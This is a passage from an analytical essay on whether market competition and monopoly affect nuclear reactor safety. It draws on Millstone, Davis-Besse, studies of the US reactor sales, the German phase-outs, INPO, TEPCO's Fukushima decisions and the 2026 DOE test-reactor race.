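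The shutdown was the main penalty. Two idle years at Units 2 and 3 would have cost the owners roughly $650m, assuming that the units would otherwise have run 80% of the time and that each megawatt-hour was worth $30 and took $7 of fuel to produce. The budget cuts would have had to save $65m a year for ten years to match that loss. The estimate excludes the cost of repairs, the loss of Unit 1 and the extra months that Unit 2 stayed shut.

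A rate-regulated utility can normally recover many of its costs from customers. Northeast Utilities planned to charge customers the whole $427m cost of dismantling the Haddam Neck plant, which closed permanently after similar inspection findings. A federal administrative judge ruled in a preliminary decision that it could not, because it had mismanaged the plant (Greenberg, 1998, *Judge Rules That Rate Payers Shouldn't Pay For Nuclear Plant Mismanagement*). Connecticut's attorney general said the ruling could save customers as much as $200m.

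MacAvoy and Rosenthal conclude that the strategy was bad for the company's investors and that the board failed to restrain it. The managers took the risk because little of the loss would fall on them. This makes the case harder to use as evidence against the profit motive, because an owner who cared about profits over twenty years would have paid for the repairs. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's income has much the same short horizon as a firm near closure.

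Cost-cutting did not cause every defect. The NRC found that the cooling pipes for Unit 1's used-fuel pool lacked small holes that stop water from siphoning out. Workers had left out the holes during modifications in 1978, years before the low-cost strategy, and in 1988.

The NRC had been slow to act. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined Millstone and two other troubled plants. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) criticised the NRC for relying heavily on owners' promises to fix their plants and for trusting that backup systems made reactors inherently safe. One of the other two plants, Cooper in Nebraska, belonged to a public power district with no shareholders, so neglect also occurred outside profit-seeking companies.

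Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, came closer to a serious accident. Ohio opened its electricity market to competition in 2001. That year, the NRC wanted the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to inspect the lid of the reactor vessel for cracks by the end of December. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressurised water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

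Market pressure discourages inspections that stop a plant from earning, and in this case the regulator gave in to the same pressure. But Northeast Utilities and FirstEnergy are well known because things went wrong. Finding out whether market pressure usually lowers safety requires comparing many reactors, including those that had no incidents.

### The sale of 48 reactors

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every American reactor. They sold 36 to merchant generators between 1999 and 2002 and another 12 between 2004 and 2007, a total of 48 of the country's 103. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) used forty years of monthly records to measure how the sales affected output.

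A rate-regulated utility has little reason to keep a reactor running, because it can pass most of the cost of an outage on to its customers. State commissions could stop a utility from passing on the cost when it is at fault, but they rarely do, because bad management is hard to tell from bad luck. No commission wants to be seen punishing a utility for a cautious shutdown, either.

A merchant generator loses income whenever its plant is offline. In Davis and Wolfram's example, a 2,000-megawatt plant selling power at $60 per megawatt-hour earns $120,000 for each additional hour it runs. Almost all of that is profit, because fuel costs only $7 per megawatt-hour and the staff are on salary. If the plant runs 85% of the year instead of 80%, its annual revenue rises by $52m.

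The sales and accompanying mergers raised output by about 10%, mainly because reactors broke down less often and returned to service sooner. The extra electricity exceeded 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year and was worth about $2.5bn. Ownership also became more concentrated, with three companies controlling over a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Davis and Wolfram found some evidence that companies with many reactors ran them better, but this accounted for very little of the gain.

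Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, points out that reactors around the world have become more reliable since the 1970s, and that the change of ownership explains only part of the improvement in American reactors.

Merchant reactors also face an unusual form of competition. Once built, a reactor is so cheap to run that it sells all the power it can make in almost any market. A new gas plant nearby can lower the price the reactor's owner receives, but it can't easily take the owner's customers and doesn't change how the owner operates the reactor. The plant sales therefore tested what happens when an owner keeps the gains from running well and bears the losses from running badly, rather than the effects of a price war.

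An owner can have that incentive without any competitors. From 1988, California paid Pacific Gas and Electric a fixed amount for every kilowatt-hour from its Diablo Canyon plant, and the plant's output rose substantially. Other states tried weaker schemes, with mixed results. Sixty reactors in 16 states were under some form of incentive regulation by the end of 1990.

### What happened to safety after the sales

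Higher output could be good or bad for safety, because an owner might get it by maintaining the plant better or by putting off work that requires a shutdown. Davis and Wolfram found the largest gains in spring and autumn, when most reactors stop to refuel and maintenance crews do much of their work. Shorter stops might result from better planning or from fewer checks.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether selling reactors affected their safety. Because safety was improving across the whole industry, the study used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. For example, if unplanned shutdowns had fallen from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 0.2 a year. Hausman also allowed for differences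 between the plants in size and technology.

The analysis used several measures of safety:

| Measure | Why it matters | Change after sale, relative to unsold reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction | Fell |
| Fires | Can disable several safety systems at once | Fell |
| Escalated enforcement | The NRC's response to more serious violations | Fell |
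| Workers' radiation exposure | Direct harm to staff, and a sign of how well they plan their work | Fell |

All four measures moved toward greater safety. The size of each change is uncertain because unsafe events are rare, and Hausman called the estimates "noisy", though they held up under several versions of the analysis. Sold reactors also ran for more hours, which gave more opportunity for something to go wrong. If a reactor runs 10% more hours with the same number of malfunctions, its malfunction rate per hour falls by about 9%.

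Hausman suggests this is because merchant generators bear the cost of their own outages, as in the earlier example of the $10m safety measure. An unexpected shutdown can last for months if the NRC finds a serious problem, so better management and maintenance raise both output and safety.

Davis and Wolfram had earlier studied automatic emergency shutdowns, or "scrams", which happen when a reactor's safety systems detect a problem. Scrams also fell after the sales. The fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the data were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 5%. Davis and Wolfram considered scrams a very imperfect measure of safety.

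Hausman's conclusion became stronger over time. In the first version of the study, Hausman (2011) wrote that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased". By 2014, Hausman claimed that safety had improved.

### Lei and Tsai's challenge

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined initiating events, which they describe as a primary measure of reactor safety. They identified several problems with the data and methods in this line of research. Correcting these made the effect of a sale much smaller and less statistically significant. The effect was not significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to the criticisms in *Comment*, a two-page article in the same journal.

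The result's dependence on 2008 and 2009 is a serious weakness. Half of the sales had taken place by 2001, so if new owners had quickly made reactors safer, the improvement should be visible well before 2008. Better maintenance may take years to improve safety, which could explain a late effect, but not why the effect disappears without those two years in particular. When events are this rare, unusual outcomes at a few reactors can change the result.

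However, a result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the sales made no difference. Lei and Tsai's criticism also applies only to the initiating events, not the other measures. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse. Hausman's 2011 wording therefore seems a fairer summary of the evidence than the stronger 2014 claim.

The Northeast Utilities case suggests another problem with the comparison. If some utilities neglected their reactors while they waited for deregulation, the harm would appear before the sales and the recovery after them. A difference-in-differences comparison would then credit the new owners with repairing damage that the approach of competition had caused. Millstone is among the plants that were sold, as Dominion, a merchant generator, bought it in March 2001. But much of its recovery happened under the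 old owner, because the NRC would not let the reactors restart without it.

Utilities could also have sold their best reactors and kept the rest, which would make the merchant generators look better than they are. This is less of a worry because the decision to sell mostly followed state policy. Nuclear plants changed hands in every state where regulators pushed utilities to sell their power stations, except California. Davis and Wolfram's study of output also included extra tests for this sort of bias.

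### The risk of a rare disaster

None of these studies can measure the risk of a large release of radiation, the danger that worries people most, because too few such accidents happen. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that each reactor had a 0.03% chance of a serious accident in a year. At that rate, 48 merchant reactors would have an 87% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the sales had doubled the danger, the chance would still be 75%. Ten years without a serious accident is therefore almost no evidence of whether the danger doubled.

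Hausman assumed instead that the risk of disaster rises and falls with the events we can count. This is reasonable for some causes of accidents, because many disasters begin with an ordinary malfunction, and fewer malfunctions mean fewer chances for one to get out of control.

The argument that profit encourages good maintenance is less convincing for equipment that sits idle until an emergency. The owner of a merchant plant loses money when a main pump fails and the reactor stops, but loses nothing that day if a backup generator fails, because the reactor keeps running. At Millstone, the NRC found problems with a backup power turbine, emergency cooling systems and a steam-driven pump that supplies water if the normal supply fails. An owner who cared only about output could have left these problems unfixed for years.

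Such defects become expensive only when a regulator finds them and closes the plant. Hausman wrote that the result depends heavily on a strong regulator and might not hold if the rules became less strict. Hausman added that the liability cap leaves owners with too little incentive of their own to avoid a catastrophe.

A closure order from the NRC is a much bigger threat to a merchant generator than a fine. In Davis and Wolfram's example, a month's closure costs the owner of a 2,000-megawatt plant more than $80m in sales. A rate-regulated utility might pass much of that loss on to its customers, so it has less to lose from the same order. Market exposure and regulation can reinforce each other in this way, but we can't separate their effects using the American record, because the NRC supervised every reactor both before and after the plants were sold.

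The threat works only if inspectors find the defects. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tends to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points, a small change that they estimate would still save the industry about $1.2bn a year in lost revenue.

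### Plants that are about to close

Hausman warned that the results might not hold for a reactor facing imminent closure, whose owner may skip some repairs. Closures were a concern when the sales began. In 1999 testimony, the GAO cited a study that found as many as 26 US nuclear sites might have to shut because their power cost more than the expected market price.

Germany offers some evidence because its government twice decided to close all of the country's reactors. In 2001, it agreed with the utilities on how much more electricity each reactor could produce, so that older reactors would generally close first. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut eight reactors at once and gave the other nine fixed closing dates.

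Schöbel, Hertwig and Rieskamp (2018), in *Phasing Out a Risky Technology*, asked whether the decisions led to an "endgame" effect. In game theory, people who cooperate while they expect to keep dealing with each other often stop when they know the end is near. A plant's managers, workers and suppliers might take less care as its closure approaches. To test this, the researchers counted the safety-related events each plant had to report to the authorities.

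| Reportable events in five years | 1996–2001 | 2001–2006 | 2006–2011 | 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 reactors in the first comparison | 475 | 658 | – | – |
| Eight that closed in 2011 | 310 | 402 | – | – |
| Eight still running in 2016 | 145 | 229 | 192 | 188 |

Reports rose by nearly 40% after the first decision, which seems to support the theory. They did not rise after the second, although the researchers had expected them to.

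The detailed figures fit the theory less well than the headline result does. The eight reactors that closed in 2011 were mostly the oldest and had the least time left under the 2001 agreement. If people become careless as closure approaches, reports should have risen most at these reactors. Reports there rose by 30%, compared with 58% at the eight younger reactors that were still running in 2016. Reports at the younger reactors then fell after 2006, although closure was getting nearer.

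The second comparison is also a weak test, because the first phase-out was in force for most of the "before" period. Owners already expected to close their reactors, so the 2011 decision may have changed less than it seems.

Reports can increase without any increase in danger, because staff may have become more willing to report small problems. According to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, none of Germany's reportable events reached level 3, a "serious incident", on the seven-level international scale.

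Sweden closed one reactor at its Barsebäck plant in 1999 and the other in 2005. Reports from the second reactor doubled from 23 in 2000 to 48 in 2004, its last full year, while the average at the country's ten other working reactors rose only from 23 to 29. The theory predicts this pattern. At the first reactor, though, reports fell from 33 in 1997 to 24 in 1999. Reports fell even faster elsewhere in Sweden, so the first reactor may still have done worse than it should have, but two cases are too few to settle anything.

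Schöbel and colleagues also ran experiments, where they could control what people knew about the end. In the first, 62 people recruited online acted as managers of a chemical plant. They earned 10 points for each year without an accident and lost 30 for each year with one. The chance of an accident began at 5%. Each year they could give up 4 points to keep that chance from growing. Otherwise it grew by a fifth, for example from 5% to 6%.

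Half of the participants knew that the plant would close after ten years. The others knew only that each year had a 90% chance of being followed by another. In the ten-year game, a manager who wants the most points should invest for the first three years and then stop, which earns 56 points on average, compared with 40 for investing every year. When the end is uncertain, a manager does better by continuing to invest.

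People did not follow this advice exactly, but their choices shifted in the predicted direction. In the tenth year, managers who knew the plant was about to close chose safety 36% of the time, compared with 71% for those who did not know. The first group had initially invested in safety almost as often as the second.

The second experiment tested whether people would be more careful if their carelessness hurt others. Three other participants now lost 15 points each when an accident happened. This made no detectable difference. In the last year, people who knew the end was near invested 41% of the time when others would suffer and 45% when only they would.

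The experiments show that a known end date can reduce spending on safety even among people who don't answer to shareholders. But participants played for about 50 cents, and nobody inspected their plants or could close them early. A real plant has engineers with professional standards and a regulator on site. The game also leaves out some problems that real plants have. The University of Basel's *Psychology* (2018), a summary of the research, warns that staff may lose motivation and skilled people may leave an industry with no future.

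A planned closure also weakens the NRC's main threat, which is to shut the reactor down. A merchant generator that expects twenty more profitable years from a reactor will spend heavily to avoid a shutdown order. If it plans to close the reactor next year, it has at most one year's profit to lose, and if it is closing the reactor because it loses money, the order may even save it money.

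## Nuclear utilities without competitors in the United States and Japan

For most of the twentieth century, American and Japanese households bought their electricity from whichever utility served their region. These regional monopolies neglected reactor safety even without competitors, which suggests that competition is not the only cause of such neglect. American utilities looked after their reactors well only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they began to inspect one another's plants. In Japan, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) hid cracks in its reactors from the authorities and put off tsunami defences at Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011.

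### Why American utilities began to police each other

On 28 March 1979, a valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Little radiation got out, but utilities went on to cancel nearly 100 reactors that they had planned or begun to build. The accident wasn't the only reason. Cooper (2012) found in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate* that by 1978 utilities had already cancelled more reactor capacity than they had completed.

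A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they were willing to pay for it because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) against all of them. Each utility's future therefore depended on the worst operator in the country. The utilities also hoped to avoid stricter NRC rules by policing themselves.

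The utilities had held regional monopolies for decades before the accident, but monopoly alone had not led them to cooperate in this way. By Rees's account, each had behaved like an "island unto itself", and managers had run reactors much as they ran coal plants. After the accident, they saw how much they could lose through another utility's mistake.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

Utilities share an interest in safety, but each can still leave the expense to others, as in the earlier example of 40 plant owners. INPO deals with this by giving each utility its own reasons to fix its plant. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the system in 2011, while considering a similar body for oil companies.

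INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were staff from other companies' plants who joined for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with known faults.

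INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and showed them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40% of sites had a 1, and only those received public congratulations at the dinner. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

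Sites with better grades also paid lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by its policyholders and covers damage and clean-up at their own sites. Dubin and Rothwell wanted this sort of discount for payments to the public. The insurer's staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but could not take copies. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight.

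All this cost little. INPO's 2010 budget was $99m, or slightly less than $1m for each of the country's 104 reactors.

INPO at first sent its inspection reports to every utility. It later restricted each report to the plant's owner, because staff spoke more openly that way. Lee Sillin, a former chairman of Northeast Utilities, led a review in 1985 that recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants. The industry accepted the review's other recommendations but refused this one, according to a 2011 report by the consultancy StoneTurn. INPO also spent nine years fighting a lawsuit by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader over access to its reports, and won in 1993.

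StoneTurn argues that publishing the results would give INPO more power over bad operators. It might also make staff less candid, and the industry has never tried it. Because the results are secret, outsiders can't check whether plants with good grades later have fewer accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial.

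### Peach Bottom

INPO had no legal power to close a plant, and its influence was uncertain until it confronted Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters.

In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart it, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed. INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and other utilities took notice.

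Peer pressure alone had not been enough, though. The reactors shut down more than two years after INPO's first warnings, and only when the NRC ordered it. The company then needed the NRC's permission to earn money from them again, which gave INPO's criticism much more force.

INPO did not prevent later failures at its members' plants either. Sillin's old company let repairs pile up at Millstone in the following decade, and Davis-Besse's reactor lid corroded almost all the way through.

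### The fall in unplanned shutdowns

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. James Ellis, INPO's president, testified in 2010 that the typical reactor had seven automatic shutdowns, or scrams, a year in the early 1980s and none in a typical year of the 2000s. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) reports over 500 scrams in 1985 and about 50 in 2007. The total in *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a count kept by the industry jobs website NukeWorker, works out to roughly 30 automatic scrams a year since 2011.

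Most of this improvement happened before utilities sold any reactors. *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996) cites an industry figure of almost 90% for the fall in scrams between 1980 and 1995. Monopolies can evidently improve a great deal without competitors.

It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no reactors outside INPO to compare with. Over the same years, the NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every site, required plants to report serious events immediately and put much more emphasis on human error. Many reactors were also new in the early 1980s, and their staff were still learning to run them. Some states had begun paying utilities more for higher output, which gave the utilities another reason to avoid shutdowns.

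Scrams are also among the easiest problems to get a utility to fix, because it loses output with each one. In *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, Blandford and May (2012) compared what the industry learned from past accidents with what it did in response. They found that it more often adopted measures that also made plants run more efficiently, such as standard operating procedures. It was slower to spend money upfront to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as on better flood defences. The fall in scrams is therefore weak evidence of whether utilities were prepared for a rare catastrophe.

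### Cooperation after the reactor sales

Merchant generators owned almost half of American reactors by 2007. Ellis testified in 2010 that every operator had remained a member of INPO since its founding, even though a company that keeps its own profits might have stopped lending its best engineers to rivals. INPO's chairman at the time was the head of Constellation Energy, a merchant generator. Industry executives and INPO's staff had drawn up INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004, after three-quarters of the reactor sales.

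INPO membership is weak evidence of real cooperation, because a company that left would probably have lost its insurance. Merchant generators could have stayed in but shared less, which would be hard to detect because INPO's work is confidential.

The companies probably did keep sharing, because merchant reactors don't take customers from one another. A company loses few sales by teaching another how to maintain a pump, and an accident at the other company's plant could still close its own. The reactor sales also left fewer companies to organise. INPO had 26 member utilities in 2010, and the NRC now lists 21 parent companies.

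Oil companies were warier than reactor owners when the National Commission proposed a drilling equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They use more varied technology, and inspectors from a rival might learn their trade secrets. They also feared that cooperating with competitors on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. Trade secrets and antitrust would also matter for an AI equivalent of INPO. Reactor owners may have kept cooperating because they hardly competed with each other from the start.

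### TEPCO hides its inspection findings

TEPCO supplied the Tokyo region and was the largest of Japan's ten regional utilities. In July 2000, an inspector who had worked at its plants for General Electric told the government that the company had falsified records of cracks. The regulator took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime gave TEPCO the inspector's name.

In August 2002, the regulator announced 29 suspected cases from the late 1980s and 1990s at Fukushima Daiichi and two other plants. Several concerned cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned. By April 2003, TEPCO had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspections and repairs. In 2007, it made further admissions, including that it had hidden an uncontrolled nuclear reaction at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978.

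Japan did not let any customers choose their electricity supplier until 2000, when it opened the market for the largest users. TEPCO had been hiding faults for more than a decade by then, so fear of losing customers to a cheaper rival cannot explain the concealment.

Japan's rules gave TEPCO a motive to hide cracks in its reactors. They included no standard for deciding which cracks were harmless and in effect required an old reactor to be in the same condition as a new one, so reporting even a minor crack could lead to a long and expensive shutdown. A strict rule can lower safety if reporting problems is expensive and inspectors rarely catch companies that hide them. Japan introduced a standard for judging cracks in 2003.

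### The tsunami defences TEPCO did not build

TEPCO built Fukushima Daiichi in the late 1960s on a coastal bluff about 35 metres high. It cut the ground down to 10 metres for the first four reactors, partly to reach solid rock and partly to reduce the cost of pumping seawater for cooling. Over the next four decades, estimates of the largest likely tsunami varied widely.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at Fukushima Daiichi |
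|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1m |
| 2002 | A method from Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7m |
| 2008 | The government's 2002 earthquake assessment | up to 15.7m |
| 2008 | A model of the tsunami of the year 869 | about 9m |
| 2009 | The civil engineers' method with newer data | 6.1m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 14–15m |

In July 2002, the Japanese government said that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where historical records showed none. It estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. TEPCO did not calculate what this meant for its Fukushima Daiichi plant until 2008.

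Engineers briefed Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, on the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate in June 2008. A seawall would take about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. In July, Muto decided to ask the civil engineering society to study the assessment before the company built anything. The study was still going on when the tsunami came. TEPCO had told the regulator about the estimate only four days earlier.

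A rough calculation compares the wall's value to society with its value to TEPCO. Suppose the wall cost ¥50bn and protected the plant for ten years, during which the chance of such an earthquake was 2%. A Tokyo court later put the losses from the accident at ¥13.3tn. If the wall would certainly have prevented them, its expected benefit was about ¥270bn, more than five times its cost. But TEPCO could lose no more than its net assets of about ¥2.5tn, so its own expected saving was at most about ¥50bn, the same as the cost of the wall.

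Japanese law does not cap a reactor owner's liability, but TEPCO still could not pay all the damages it owed. Its shares fell by 90% after the accident, as Cooper notes, and the government stepped in to fund compensation and later took control of the company. The calculation somewhat overstates the wall's value, because not every earthquake on that stretch would have flooded the plant.

However, TEPCO was a monopoly with regulated prices, so it could have passed much of the wall's cost on to its customers and should have been willing to build it.

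Fear of a shutdown better explains TEPCO's reluctance to build a seawall. An earthquake in July 2007 had closed all seven reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and pushed the company into its first annual loss in 28 years. A former manager told prosecutors that executives worried they would have to close Fukushima Daiichi too if they admitted it needed a wall. Fukushima Daiichi could produce about 4,700 megawatts. If it would otherwise have run 70% of the time, and replacement power cost an extra ¥10 per kilowatt-hour, closing it would have cost nearly ¥290bn a year, almost six times the assumed price of the wall.

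TEPCO thus had the same reason to avoid a safety measure that a merchant generator has to avoid shutting down its plant for an inspection. A monopoly also has this incentive if it bears enough of the cost of an outage.

### The regulator and the courts

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission that Japan's parliament set up after the Fukushima accident reported in July 2012 that the utilities had captured the regulators. Through their trade federation, the utilities had lobbied against new requirements for existing reactors, and the regulators had often given way. Since 2006, both TEPCO and the agency had known that a tsunami that reached the level of the plant could cut off all its power, but the agency did not order the company to act. The commission called the accident a man-made disaster that "could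 and should have been foreseen and prevented".

The courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives were to blame.

| Date | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Criminal trial of three former executives | Not guilty |
| June 2022 | Evacuees' claims against the state, Supreme Court | State not liable |
| July 2022 | Shareholders' claim against former executives | Four ordered to pay TEPCO ¥13.3tn |
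| January 2023 | Appeal in the criminal case | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Criminal case, Supreme Court | Acquittals of two made final |
| June 2025 | Appeal in the shareholders' case | Order to pay overturned |

The July 2022 ruling was the first to hold TEPCO's former managers liable (Johnston, *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*, 2022). Much of the argument was about whether the government's earthquake assessment was credible enough to act on, and the district court thought it was. The Tokyo High Court decided in 2025 that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The judges held that the long-term forecasts were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over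 Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

It is also unclear whether a seawall built to the 2008 design would have kept the water out. When the Supreme Court cleared the state in 2022, it reasoned that the earthquake was much larger than forecast and that the water came from a different direction. The district court in the shareholders' case thought a cheaper measure, making the buildings and key equipment rooms watertight, would probably have prevented the disaster.

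These cases give future executives little reason to act on an uncertain warning. Even the ¥13.3tn order could at most have bankrupted the four people it applied to, because it was far more than they could pay, and since the 2025 ruling they owe nothing.

### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric, which supplied the region north of TEPCO's, also had a regional monopoly and the same regulator. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but all three of its reactors shut down safely. Hundreds of people who had lost their homes took shelter at the plant.

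Onagawa survived mainly because Tohoku Electric had built it 14.8 metres above the sea. When the company planned the plant around 1970, it expected a tsunami of only about three metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who advised on the project, insisted on much higher ground because he knew of the great tsunami of 869. Tohoku Electric later raised its estimate to 9.1 metres and strengthened the slope facing the sea.

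The plant was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left less than a metre to spare above the water. Seawater still flooded part of a building at Unit 2, and only one of the five outside power lines kept working.

Tohoku Electric's success shows that a Japanese monopoly under a weak regulator could still choose to be careful. It may not show that the company cared more about safety than TEPCO did in 2008. Hirai argued for higher ground before the plant was built, when it meant higher construction and pumping costs but no lost output. TEPCO's executives had to consider closing a working plant and admitting that it had been unsafe for decades. They would not have faced that choice if TEPCO had left more of its bluff in place in the 1960s.

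### Whether monopoly made the difference

TEPCO's record shows that a firm can neglect safety even without competitors. The best evidence is that TEPCO falsified inspections before any of its customers could choose their supplier. The seawall decision is weaker evidence because by 2008 large customers could choose their supplier, and TEPCO was trying to cut its costs. But new suppliers had won only a few per cent of the market, so competition can hardly have been the main pressure on TEPCO.

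Competition may still be harmful. A company with TEPCO's finances and regulator might have behaved even worse in a price war. Neither country's history can test this, because the utilities in each were monopolies both before and after their behaviour changed.

Rees's argument should have applied in Japan too. After Fukushima, the country shut down all its reactors, including those the tsunami had not touched. Tohoku Electric's Unit 2 at Onagawa had survived but did not restart until October 2024, so the company lost more than 13 years of the reactor's output because of TEPCO's failure. Yet Japan's utilities had never pressured TEPCO as American utilities had pressured Philadelphia Electric.

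Two differences may explain this. American utilities had already been through an accident at home and seen what it did to the industry. The NRC could also close a plant and keep it closed, as it did at Peach Bottom, whereas the Japanese regulator seldom confronted the utilities. In both countries, the utilities could work together more easily because they were monopolies, but the Japanese utilities used their federation to resist new rules, while INPO is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power. The National Commission thought it essential to keep lobbying separate from safety work, because the American oil industry's main lobby group also wrote its safety standards, which had sunk so low that almost any company could meet them.

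Japan replaced its regulator in 2012 with one outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and the utilities founded a body modelled on INPO the same year. Deception has continued, however. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* reports that the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric, the country's third-largest utility, resigned in 2026 because the company had manipulated earthquake data for two reactors for years. Chubu withdrew its applications to restart them. By then all Japanese customers could choose their supplier, but Chubu had a similar motive to TEPCO's when TEPCO was a monopoly, since both of Chubu's reactors had been idle since 2011 and could earn nothing until the regulator accepted the data.

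## The 2025–2026 race to start new test reactors

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental nuclear reactors, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. The companies that took part were mostly small and new, and they hoped to sell reactors in large numbers later. They had much stronger reasons to hurry than the owners of existing plants did, so this is the closest thing in nuclear power to a race to be first. But the government also set the deadline and rewrote the safety rules, so it is hard to isolate the effect of competition.

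### Approval without the NRC

A company that wants to sell nuclear electricity to the grid needs a licence from the NRC. Under a 1954 law, the Department of Energy can approve and regulate its own reactors, including test reactors that companies build for it under contract. Supporters expect this route to be faster than NRC licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

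The department used this power to set up the Reactor Pilot Program for companies developing advanced reactors, which US law defines as designs with "significant improvements" over existing commercial ones. It selected the first 11 projects in August 2025.

According to NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), the department also completely rewrote its safety and security standards to make approval easier, and it exempted the new reactors from environmental review. It consulted the companies, but not the public, about the new standards. The department said that the rules it had cut were "unnecessary" and that safety had not suffered.

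The Department of Energy was therefore regulating companies that it was also promoting, with a presidential deadline to meet. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) recounts how Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because its duty to promote nuclear power might compromise its duty to regulate safety. The NRC took over regulation in 1975. Japan left both jobs in one ministry until after the Fukushima accident.

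### Four reactors by the deadline

The companies were racing to reach criticality, the point at which a reactor sustains a controlled chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Each split causes an average of k further splits. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, grows if k is above 1, and continues steadily at criticality, when k equals 1.

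A reactor can be critical while producing almost no heat, which engineers call zero-power criticality. A zero-power test shows whether the fuel, controls and physics calculations work as expected, but it reveals little about whether the cooling system could remove enough heat at full power.

Antares Nuclear was the first to start its reactor, on 4 June 2026, with a zero-power test of Mark-0 at Idaho National Laboratory, the Department of Energy announced. Valar Atomics followed on 18 June with Ward 250, which the US military had flown from California to Utah in February. Ward 250 was the first department-approved reactor to go critical outside a national laboratory, according to Iron County Today's *Ward 250 Reactor Reaches Criticality in Emery County* (2026). Valar then raised the power, and by the end of June the reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat in a tentlike structure in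 the desert.

Deployable Energy's Unity reactor became the third to reach criticality at the start of July. Aalo Atomics' reactor became the fourth at 00:20 on 4 July, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). At least seven of the original 11 projects missed the deadline. One was Radiant's, which the company's chief nuclear officer had said in June would probably be late.

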